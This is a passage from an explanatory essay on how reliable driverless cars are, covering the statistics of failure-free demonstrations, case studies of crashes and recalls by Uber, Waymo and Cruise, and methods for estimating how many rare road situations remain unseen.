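At 95 percent confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3. If F is the failure rate per mile, then R = 1 − F, and for small F the denominator is very close to −F. So n is roughly 3/F, and the highest failure rate still consistent with n miles without a failure is roughly 3/n.

Suppose the ride was 20 miles long. The exact formula gives R = 0.861 and F = 0.139, or one failure every 7 miles. A perfect ride therefore rules out only cars that fail more often than that. A car that failed every 10 miles on average would still give a perfect 20-mile ride about one time in eight.

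Recent drives have been much longer. *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026) reports a supervised trip of 3,081 miles in which the only disengagement happened when someone accidentally touched the wheel. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes another owner's coast-to-coast drive as part of a streak of more than 12,000 miles. The table is based on the assumption that none of these miles included a failure.

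| Miles without a failure | Worst failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | One every 7 miles |
| 1,000 (Google's ten routes) | One every 330 miles |
| 3,081 (Los Angeles to New York) | One every 1,030 miles |
| 12,000 (the owner's streak) | One every 4,000 miles |
| 3.9 million | One every 1.3 million miles, the human rate for reported injuries |

For deaths, Kalra and Paddock's figure is 275 million miles.

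Even these modest bounds hold only if demonstrators fix the trial in advance and report it whatever the result, and they often do neither. The team that reached New York had tested earlier versions of Tesla's software against the same goal. Of the many Tesla owners, people hear about those with the longest streaks. Waymo's account of Google's ten routes doesn't include the number of failed attempts.

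Tesla's 2016 figures show how far retakes can go. With a disengagement every 3 miles on average, a car would complete a 10-mile route without one about once in 27 attempts. Tesla drove roughly 530 miles over those few days in October, enough for 53 attempts, of which about two would have been clean. (The length of the route is invented, and the calculation assumes that disengagements came at random.)

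A failed demonstration is much more informative than a successful one. A car that averages one serious failure per million miles would have one in only 1 of every 50,000 rides of 20 miles. A guest who sees such a failure can be fairly confident that the car is far less reliable than that.

### The march of nines

Karpathy explains the long wait after that perfect ride as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine. Getting to 99 percent takes about as much work again, and so does every further nine. Karpathy estimates that Tesla's team got through two or three nines in about five years.

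On this account, the first unit of work removes 90 of every 100 original failures, the second removes 9, and the third removes fewer than one. Progress looks fast at first and then seems to stall, even though the team works just as hard.

Tesla took between 1.7 and 2.5 years per nine. At that pace, a prototype with one nine would need another 8 to 13 years to match human drivers, who have six nines of reliability per mile for reported injuries. This estimate also depends on the unit, which Karpathy doesn't specify. A car that completes 90 percent of its 10-mile rides has one nine per ride, but it fails about once every 95 miles, which is nearly two nines per mile.

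The idea that each nine takes the same amount of work is one engineer's rule of thumb. Waymo's disengagement reports, though of limited value, allow a rough check. Its miles per disengagement rose from about 1,250 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018 and 29,945 in 2020. That is a 24-fold improvement, or 1.4 nines in five years, and the pace slowed slightly towards the end. There is no strong reason to expect the work per nine to stay constant. The remaining failures become rarer and take longer to find, but larger fleets and better models make them easier to find and fix.

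Karpathy expects the same march in other AI products where failures do serious harm. His example, in the October 2025 interview, is production software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. Marcus made a related argument in 2023 in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, predicting that edge cases would also cause problems in medical AI and home robots. He thought California had been reckless to let Cruise and Waymo expand across San Francisco. Cruise lost its permits within months, but Waymo's cars have since covered hundreds of millions of miles without a driver, so edge cases can delay a product for years without stopping it permanently.

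Patel raised two objections to the comparison. The first was that developers of driverless cars spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Moving AI into a new kind of work might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy was not convinced, because the models still made mistakes and had many gaps. The second objection was that another copy of a program costs far less than another car, and Karpathy agreed.

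A more basic reply is that tasks need fewer nines when errors do little harm and can be undone. Karpathy accepts this for much of vibe coding, in which people describe a program and let the AI write it. Suppose an AI system attempts tasks that would take a person an hour, and checking each result takes five minutes. If it fails 30 percent of the time and the user discards the failures, it still saves an average of 37 minutes per task, even though its reliability is below one nine, or 90 percent.

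Some failures might get past the check and destroy a database that takes 10,000 hours of work to rebuild. The system would then save time overall only if such failures happened in fewer than about one in 16,000 tasks. The number of nines a product needs therefore depends mainly on the errors that nobody catches in time and whether anyone can undo them. A user who checks every result does much the same job as a safety driver, and a company that wants to remove that user needs a far more reliable system.

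Faster systems need to be more reliable. Patel suggested that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and pointed out that a coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make one much sooner because it works constantly.

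## Sorting the rare situations that have defeated driverless cars

Engineers can count failures to measure how far a prototype is from its target, but to fix them they need to know what caused each one. The most detailed public evidence comes from crash investigations and from the recall reports that companies file with NHTSA. A company usually carries out a recall of driverless cars by sending new software to its whole fleet, often before it files the report.

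The documented failures fall roughly into five kinds, which need different remedies.

| Kind of situation | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects | A chain across a driveway | More examples, and software that avoids obstacles it cannot name |
| Familiar objects in a meaningful combination | A stop sign in a worker's hand | Pairs of examples that differ only in the detail that matters |
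| People whose authority overrides the normal rules | A police officer waving cars through a red light | Software that ranks the officer above the light, with remote staff as a backup |
| Unusual surroundings | A flooded road | Keeping the car away, or making it stop |
| The moments after a crash | A person trapped under the car | Staying still until a human has checked |

Academic researchers have made more formal lists of "corner cases", a term they use much like "edge cases". *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein et al., 2020) proposes five levels, ordered by how hard each is to detect in camera images. The easiest to detect are faults in the image itself, such as dead pixels. Broad changes in appearance come next, followed by unknown objects, then known objects in unusual places or numbers. The hardest are situations that become apparent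 only over a sequence of images.

That order suits an engineer building a detector for abnormal images. It is less useful for sorting failures because it covers only perception. Some cars have perceived a situation correctly and then done the wrong thing.

### Objects the software cannot classify

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

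Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The car could have stopped in about 30 metres. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between those labels several times before changing to "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

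The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent sudden stops for false alarms, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The safety driver was supposed to catch this kind of mistake, but had been watching a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its safety drivers. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and it switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

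Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It rewrote the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, removed the braking delay and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Nobody learned whether the changes would have been enough without a safety driver, because Uber handed its self-driving unit to the developer Aurora in a deal announced in December 2020.

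Uber's software had to classify Herzberg before it could predict where she would go. A more robust design brakes for any solid object moving into the car's path, however the software classifies it.

Driverless cars have also hit stationary objects. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars that had run software released before November 7, 2024. Cars with this software had hit chains, gates and similar barriers at low speed, without injuring anyone. Waymo had updated all the cars by the time it filed the recall, and NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, so the update seems to have fixed the problem.

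### Familiar objects that mean something together

Koopman lists clues that could help software tell a construction worker's hand-held stop sign from a fixed one, but most can fail. The worker should be wearing high-visibility clothing, but may not be. The roadworks may be out of sight around a corner. A detailed map can show the permanent signs, but maps contain errors and some cars don't have one. Software can also give the sign too much weight. If a student at a street corner has a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt, the car still needs to recognise the student as a pedestrian.

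A combination of this kind caused two crashes in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out across two lanes. A Waymo car detected the pickup but mispredicted its path and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated its software within weeks and recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024.

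The second crash shows a disadvantage of a fleet, since every car with the same software has the same weaknesses. It is hard to judge from road driving whether the repair worked, because a situation this rare might not come up again for years.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

School buses are much more common. A school bus is like any other large, slow vehicle until its stop arm is out and its red lights are flashing. Texas law then requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped, including oncoming drivers on an undivided road. Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly from September 2025, and the attempts to fix the problem are among the best-documented repairs of a driverless system.

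Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the original fault to two parts of the software. The first, which had not caused this problem before, keeps the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The second, a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, arrived in a release dated August 20, 2025. With the new predictions, some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, so they drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

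Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October, its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and identified the cause. NHTSA saw media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta and opened an investigation on October 17, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo sent out a correction between November 5 and November 17.

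Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a November 20 letter from the school district's lawyers, lists 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. One car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon.

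Those five violations are weak evidence against the update, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. An incident on December 1 is stronger evidence. The district's police chief told Fox Business that every car had the update by then, and that the bus had been displaying its red lights for nearly a minute when a Waymo car passed it (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*).

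NHTSA was also pressing Waymo. In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped driving at those hours and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on December 2 to file one, and the company submitted the report on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and required no further work because Waymo considered the November update the remedy. No car had hit anyone in these incidents.

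Waymo kept its cars on the road during school hours and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), believed that the update had made them better than human drivers around school buses. That is a low standard, since NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations to drivers of all kinds since August. Waymo's 19 violations would be about one in 350 of these. Before the update, its cars did better than average only if they made up more than about one in 350 of the vehicles that encountered the district's stopped buses, and nobody has published that share.

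In early December the district tried to help Waymo collect examples by offering a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Waymo said it collected data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations followed.

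Koopman treats this as a case of failed retraining and speculates that end-to-end learning is the cause, because a developer may struggle to find the training data that will remove an unwanted behavior from such a system. That explanation doesn't fit the original fault very well. Waymo blamed a feature that prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped, and more pictures of flashing lights would not correct that priority. The session was also short, and a parking lot has none of the surrounding traffic whose movements the software must predict.

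A later incident had a different immediate cause, a human error. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus coming the other way. The software sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Better training data might have made the question to remote assistance unnecessary.

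The published counts are hard to compare because they cover different things.

| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 14, 2025 | 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the original fault |
| November 20, 2025 | 19 | Violations in the Austin district's letter |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Violations confirmed by the Austin district |
| March 2026 | 25 | Tickets the Austin district had issued to Waymo |
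| November 2026 | Confidential | Incidents known to NHTSA |

The March figure comes from The Texas Tribune (2026). In the same article, Travis Pickford, the district police's assistant chief, said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket but that "the Waymos were not learning". But the district's count rose more slowly from November 20 to early March, by six in about 15 weeks, or 0.4 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. The update probably removed much of the problem without ending it.

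On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed, though it can lead to another recall.

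NHTSA's statement seems odd given that 19 of the 25 Austin cases had come to light by November 20. The agency is presumably counting many events that never led to an Austin ticket. Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, and Waymo's monitoring finds incidents that the police never see. NHTSA also uses a broader definition, which in its December 2025 information request included passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm.

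Most of the incidents came after the update, but the rate did not necessarily rise, because the fault was active for only about two months before the update, and nearly a year passed between the update and the query. Outsiders can't calculate the two rates, because the total in the NHTSA filing is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, though schools were closed for part of that time. Correcting the fault Waymo found in October 2025 does not seem to have corrected everything that could send a car past a school bus.

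### People who can overrule the signals

A police officer can wave a driver through a red light or hold traffic at a green one. Waymo filed a recall in November 2026 because its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped for officers' hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. Another press report, listed in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, gives 3,871.

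Waymo had already sent out a software update for the hand signals when it filed the recall. It is too early to know whether that update has worked. Waymo had also completed an update before it filed the school-bus recall, but the violations continued.

The same month, the California Highway Patrol was running a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. A Waymo car tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. As Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, a driver who has never seen this manoeuvre will still slow down and stay behind the police car. The driver understands what the officer is trying to achieve, even without a traffic sign.

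More examples of arm movements would help only partly, because software also has to work out whose signals to follow. Hogan asks what should happen if the person waving a car through a red light isn't an officer, or if the car loses sight of the officer halfway through. A prankster can send a car into cross traffic if the software follows anyone who waves, but software that follows only people in uniform may ignore a city worker directing cars after a crash or during a power cut like the one in San Francisco in December 2025.

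Police can also move the car themselves. On March 1, 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. An officer got in and drove the car into a parking garage within two minutes, and the ambulance found another route. According to The Texas Tribune, local emergency officials said the delay did not significantly affect their response. This works only when an officer is nearby and has time.

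### Roads the car should not enter

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but still drove into the flood.

The perception system worked in this case, but the software chose the wrong action. Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle, but the software may have little evidence of the water's depth, because cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface of muddy water. When the car could lose control, that uncertainty is a good reason to stop, even though stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end crash.

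Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on May 6, covers 3,791 vehicles and driving systems dating back to March 2022. The weakness may therefore have been present for four years before a car met the conditions that exposed it.

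Waymo restricted the cars quickly, but this did not change what a car does when it reaches water. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the final remedy. Until that is ready, the protection depends on predicting where water will be, so it could fail if a water main bursts on a dry day. Freeway construction zones, the subject of Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also count as unusual surroundings.

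### The moments after a crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved. The software had wrongly registered a side impact, and it was designed to move the car out of the lane after one. A left-side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify or track them.

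For many minor collisions, the right minimal risk condition is a stop at the side of the road, but a car with a person under it should stay where it has stopped. A human driver who had just felt an impact and could no longer see the pedestrian would probably have got out to look.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so they would stay still after a crash like this one. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state's DMV said the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise never returned to driverless service, so the change never got a real test.

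Cruise's car made its worst mistake when it moved again after stopping. Waymo's cars also moved off too soon at school buses and failed to stay stopped for police. Developers have good reason to discourage needless stopping, since a stationary robotaxi can block a street or delay an ambulance. Austin has logged 230 problems with driverless cars since 2023, including blocked traffic. A stronger rule to stay stopped would prevent some dangerous restarts but cause more blockages, so developers have to decide which situations justify the delay.

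### How rare the situations were

Few of these situations would surprise a human driver. The frequencies in this table are rough judgements.

| Situation | How often people encounter it | Why the software failed |
|---|---|---|
| Person crossing away from a crosswalk | Daily in a city | The design made no allowance for it |
| Gate or chain | Daily in a city | Probably poor detection |
| School bus with its stop arm out | Every school day | A new prediction method set off an older feature; the later causes are partly unknown |
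| Officer directing traffic by hand | Several times a year | The car did not stay stopped |
| Flooded road | Occasionally, and mostly in predictable weather | The car slowed but did not stop |
| Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Almost never | The software mispredicted its path |
| Pedestrian thrown under the car by another vehicle | Almost never | The software registered the wrong kind of impact |

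School buses are the clearest example of a common situation. The Austin district has 519 of them. If each makes 20 stops a day (an invented figure), drivers have more than 10,000 chances a day to pass one illegally. The industry had also encountered hand signals before, since Austin's log includes driverless cars that ignored police directions.

Only the towed pickup and the Cruise crash look rare. Cruise estimated that its cars would have had a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is still frequent for a large fleet, since it would mean about 3 to 27 such crashes over the 270 million driverless miles that Waymo has reported.

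Developers may have collected too few examples of common situations such as gates and hand signals, though the public documents don't settle this. Other failures had different causes. Uber's engineers left a common behaviour out of their design. A software change caused the original school-bus fault, and more examples might have exposed it in testing, but a lack of examples didn't cause it. At the flood, Waymo's software detected the hazard and the car still drove on.

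Recalls and investigations also overrepresent mistakes in common situations, which recur until a school district or a regulator notices. A mistake in a very rare situation may happen once, harm nobody and leave no public record, so the true share of rare situations is probably higher than two in seven.

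## Estimating how many rare situations remain unseen

Crash investigations and recalls cover only situations that a car has already met. A developer also needs to know how much risk remains in situations that none of its cars has met, because that determines whether more testing will bring the failure rate down to the target. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* summarises a 2018 position paper, which argues that a "drive/fail/fix" cycle, in which a prototype is driven until it mishandles something, fixed and driven again, may never make a car acceptably safe, because surprises may have a heavy tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare kinds of situation together make up a large share of the total probability, so cars keep meeting new kinds even after a great deal of driving.

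### How drive, fail, fix can stall

Call any situation that the car mishandles a surprise, and suppose that surprise number i has probability pᵢ of turning up on any given mile. The chance that it hasn't turned up after n miles is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. If it has turned up, the engineers have fixed it and it no longer matters. If it hasn't, it will go on causing failures at its old rate, pᵢ. Adding up all the kinds gives the expected rate of surprises that remain:

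Residual rate after n miles = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

In each of two hypothetical worlds, a new prototype meets one surprise every 10,000 miles. In the first, there are only ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100,000 miles. Over a million miles, each kind would come up ten times on average. The chance that a particular kind never comes up is about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers have almost certainly fixed all ten kinds, and the expected residual rate is one surprise every 220 million miles.

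In the other world there are 10,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The car still meets about 100 surprises in its first million miles, but nearly all of them are of different kinds. After the engineers fix them, about 9,900 kinds remain, and the average distance between surprises has risen only 1 percent, to 10,100 miles, even though this team has made ten times as many repairs as the other. During the first 10,000 miles, neither team could have told which world it was in, since each would have seen about one surprise.

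Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, makes the same comparison with larger numbers, assuming one surprise every million miles and a billion miles of testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the fleet encounters each about ten times. If there are 100,000, it encounters about 1 percent of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman calls this the heavy tail testing ceiling. Enough driving would eventually overcome it, but few companies could wait that long.

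Real surprises vary in frequency. A mixed world might have 2 kinds of surprise that each occur once every 100,000 miles, 20 that each occur once every million, 200 once every 10 million, 2,000 once every 100 million and 20,000 once every billion. Each group causes one surprise every 50,000 miles, so the five groups together again cause one every 10,000 miles. The table gives the average number of miles between the remaining surprises.

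| Miles driven | Ten kinds | 10,000 kinds | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 27,200 | 10,010 | 11,700 |
| 1 million | 220 million | 10,100 | 15,300 |
| 10 million | Almost certainly none left | 11,100 | 22,100 |
| 100 million | Almost certainly none left | 27,200 | 39,300 |
| 1 billion | Almost certainly none left | 220 million | 136,000 |

After the first million miles in the mixed world, each tenfold increase in driving removes roughly another fifth of the original surprises. Reducing them to a tenth of their original level takes about 700 million miles. This is more pessimistic than Karpathy's march of nines, in which every tenfold reduction takes about the same amount of work.

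The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that engineers notice every surprise, that their first repair works and that no new kinds of surprise appear. The school-bus violations in Austin show that a repair can fall short. Freeway construction zones seem to be another example. Waymo filed a recall over them in 2026, and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November, after repeated construction-zone incidents led California regulators to intervene.

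If each repair had only a 50% chance of working, then after a million miles the ten-kind world would have one surprise every 1.5 million miles instead of one every 220 million. The 10,000-kind world would hardly change, because the difficulty there is finding the surprises.

Nobody knows which of these worlds is closest to real traffic. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his 2018 slides. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a power law fits the rare extremes of risky driving in datasets from several continents, for both human drivers and automated cars. Under a power law, extreme behaviour is much more common than under a bell curve. This supports the idea that road users' behaviour has heavy tails, but it is only indirect evidence about how many kinds of situation a car can meet, which the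 study didn't count.

### Learning from what has turned up once

How often surprises repeat in a test log gives some indication of how many kinds the team has yet to see. The team has probably seen most of the common kinds if nearly every surprise is a repeat, but there are probably many more to come if nearly every one is unique.

Good (1953) turned this idea into a formula in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* and gave much of the credit to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches N animals, and n₁ species appear in the catch exactly once. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is then approximately n₁/N. For a test fleet, N is the number of surprises in the log, and n₁ is the number of kinds of surprise that appear exactly once.

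A kind of situation with probability p per mile comes up exactly once in n miles with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The sum of this over all kinds is the expected number of kinds seen once. Dividing it by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the residual rate after n − 1 miles. A team can therefore estimate how often new kinds will turn up by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of miles driven.

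After a million miles, the log in each of the invented worlds would contain about 100 surprises. In the ten-kind world, probably none of the kinds would have come up only once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is new would be about zero. In the 10,000-kind world, 99 kinds would have come up only once, so the estimate would be 99 percent. In the mixed world, about 65 kinds would have come up only once, so the estimate would be about 65 percent, and the team should expect a new kind of surprise about every 15,000 miles.

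The estimate doesn't require anyone to know how many kinds of situation exist, and data of this sort cannot put an upper limit on that number. Efron and Thisted (1976) had the same problem with Shakespeare's vocabulary. Of the 31,534 different words in their count, 14,376 appeared only once. They estimated that at least 35,000 more words remained unseen, but could not set an upper limit. A developer doesn't need one, because the failure rate depends on the combined probability of the unseen kinds. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that the expected value of this probability, called the "missing mass", depends almost entirely on the counts expected in the sample.

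The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many surprises the fleet has logged, regardless of how many miles it has driven. According to Lee and Böhme, the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of surprises, so a team needs about four times as many to halve it. With only 100 surprises in the log, an estimate of 65 percent could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Once engineers have fixed a problem, the car should handle it the next time, so a log of failures won't show the repeat. Every failure would then look unique, even if there were only ten kinds of rare situation. The team therefore has to keep counting encounters with situations that the car now handles.

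Someone also has to decide what counts as a new kind of situation. Tech Brew (2026) describes edge cases as theoretically infinite in variety. A pedestrian carrying a disco ball is a new kind if the log classifies pedestrians by what they carry, but not if it puts all pedestrians in one category. The most useful rule is probably to group situations that the same fix would handle, though engineers may not know whether a fix handles both until they try it.

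*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) instead calculates how much data a team needs. The method adds an imaginary category with a chosen frequency to the known ones, then draws scenarios at random until every category has appeared. Repeating this shows how large a dataset must be to include everything above that frequency with, say, 95 percent confidence.

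To be 95 percent confident of having seen every kind of rare situation, a team would need to drive about 530,000 miles in the world with ten kinds and 1.2 billion miles in the world with 10,000. The method adds only one imaginary category, so it is too lenient if thousands of unknown kinds exist, because a team is much more likely to miss at least one of thousands than to miss a particular one. The method also ignores situations rarer than the chosen frequency.

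A very rare kind of situation can matter a great deal if it is deadly. One that occurs once every 10 million miles and kills someone each time would cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eight times the 2024 rate for human drivers. A million-mile test would miss it nine times out of ten, and the estimate based on kinds seen once could still be close to zero.

### What Waymo found in 6.4 million miles

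*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its driving logs for rare scenarios to build a dataset for outside researchers. In one test of the method, hand-written rules and an AI model that can interpret images selected 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then kept about 30 percent of the matches, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total.

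The scenarios may be less rare than they seem, because the 0.03 percent is a share of the driving. Each clip in the dataset lasts 20 seconds, in which a car averaging 30.9 mph covers about 0.17 miles. If the 2,000 miles consisted of clips like these, they would make up about 12,000 clips, or one for every 530 miles driven. An average American driver would then meet such a scenario every two or three weeks.

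That seems plausible because the criteria include an aggressive cut-in, a group of cyclists, an animal on the road, an emergency vehicle blocking the way and even a fire at the roadside. The 0.03 percent covers all of these together, so any particular kind may be far rarer.

The figure helps with planning because it shows how much ordinary driving a company has to sift to collect interesting examples. It is not a failure rate, since the car or its human driver may have handled every one of these scenarios well. It also gives little idea of what remains unseen. The search could find only what its designers thought to look for, and the reviewers checked only the matches, so they would not have seen anything the search missed in the other 6.38 million miles.

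Good's formula also doesn't work on the dataset's 11 categories. They are broad headings such as "Construction" and "Pedestrians", and one of them is "Others", so no scenario could ever count as new. A proper estimate would need a much finer list of the kinds of scenario, with the number of times each occurred.

### Rare events in a large fleet

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds 50 million miles of driverless operation a quarter, or just under 4 million a week. At that rate, an event that happens once in 10 million miles would happen about every two and a half weeks.

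| Event occurs once every | Average driver waits | Fleet driving 4 million miles a week waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 88 years | Less than 2 days |
| 10 million miles | 880 years | 2.5 weeks |
| 100 million miles | 8,800 years | About 6 months |
| 1 billion miles | 88,000 years | Nearly 5 years |

This is a great advantage for learning. Waymo's total of 270 million miles would cut surprises in the 10,000-kind world by 93 percent, to one every 149,000 miles. In the mixed world, a surprise would still occur every 60,000 miles. In Koopman's 100,000-kind world, the same mileage would reduce surprises by less than 1 percent.

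A growing fleet can nevertheless have more incidents while each car becomes safer. Suppose a company in the mixed world starts with test cars that drive 100,000 miles a week and meet ten surprises in that time. After 270 million miles of driving and repairs, its cars meet surprises only a sixth as often per mile, but the fleet now drives 4 million miles a week and meets about 66. People following the news would see far more failures than before.

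This may partly explain what The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes, which is that Waymo's cars keep running into new and unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 American cities and beyond. New cities also change the probabilities in the formula. A situation that almost never occurs in Phoenix may occur every week in a city with snow, so some of the experience from the old cities won't carry over. Outsiders can't separate these effects from a real decline in safety by counting incidents alone. They also need the miles driven in each city and some record of which incidents were new.

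### Whether one repair can cover many situations

Koopman's pessimistic conclusion holds only if each kind of rare situation needs its own fix. People don't learn to drive one situation at a time, and software may not have to either. If Uber's car had braked for any solid object moving into its path, it would not have needed separate training on pedestrians, bicycles and people pushing bicycles.

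Suppose each repair in the world with 10,000 kinds also fixes 99 related kinds. The world then behaves as if it had 100 kinds, each occurring once every million miles. After 10 million miles of driving, the distance between surprises would be 220 million miles instead of 11,100. Reaching the same distance with repairs that each fix only one kind would take 100 times as much driving.

Xu and colleagues provide a little evidence on how well current systems generalise. They had models choose a path in rare scenes and scored each choice out of 10 by how closely it matched paths that human raters had judged. A model built on Google's Gemini scored 7.14 before it was trained on the dataset's rare scenes and 7.22 afterwards. Using more cameras and sampling several answers raised the score to 7.39. Most of the model's performance therefore came from its earlier training, which suggests that general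 knowledge may carry over to rare scenes.

But the average doesn't show how bad the worst mistakes are, because no choice can score below 4. In one of the paper's examples, a model turns right where every rated path turns left, and it still gets a 4. An average of 7.39 could mean that about 15 percent of choices scored 4 and the rest scored 8. The test scenes are also similar in type to the training scenes, so the scores are a better measure of how models handle new examples of known categories than of how they handle unforeseen situations.

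The main reason for doubt is that familiar objects can combine in so many ways. A set of 100 objects contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations need no special response, but a few, such as a worker holding a stop sign, change what the car should do. Koopman accepted in 2018 that developers could use their data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, but thought this would help without being enough. Waymo says it is impossible to find every edge case on the road. Whether more or better data can close the gap depends on how developers train the system.

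### Whether the car can simply slow down

A car can get through a surprise safely without understanding it. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see from a distance. Driving between the person and the dog would have caught the leash. Koopman had no rule for this situation, but slowing down gave enough time to work it out.

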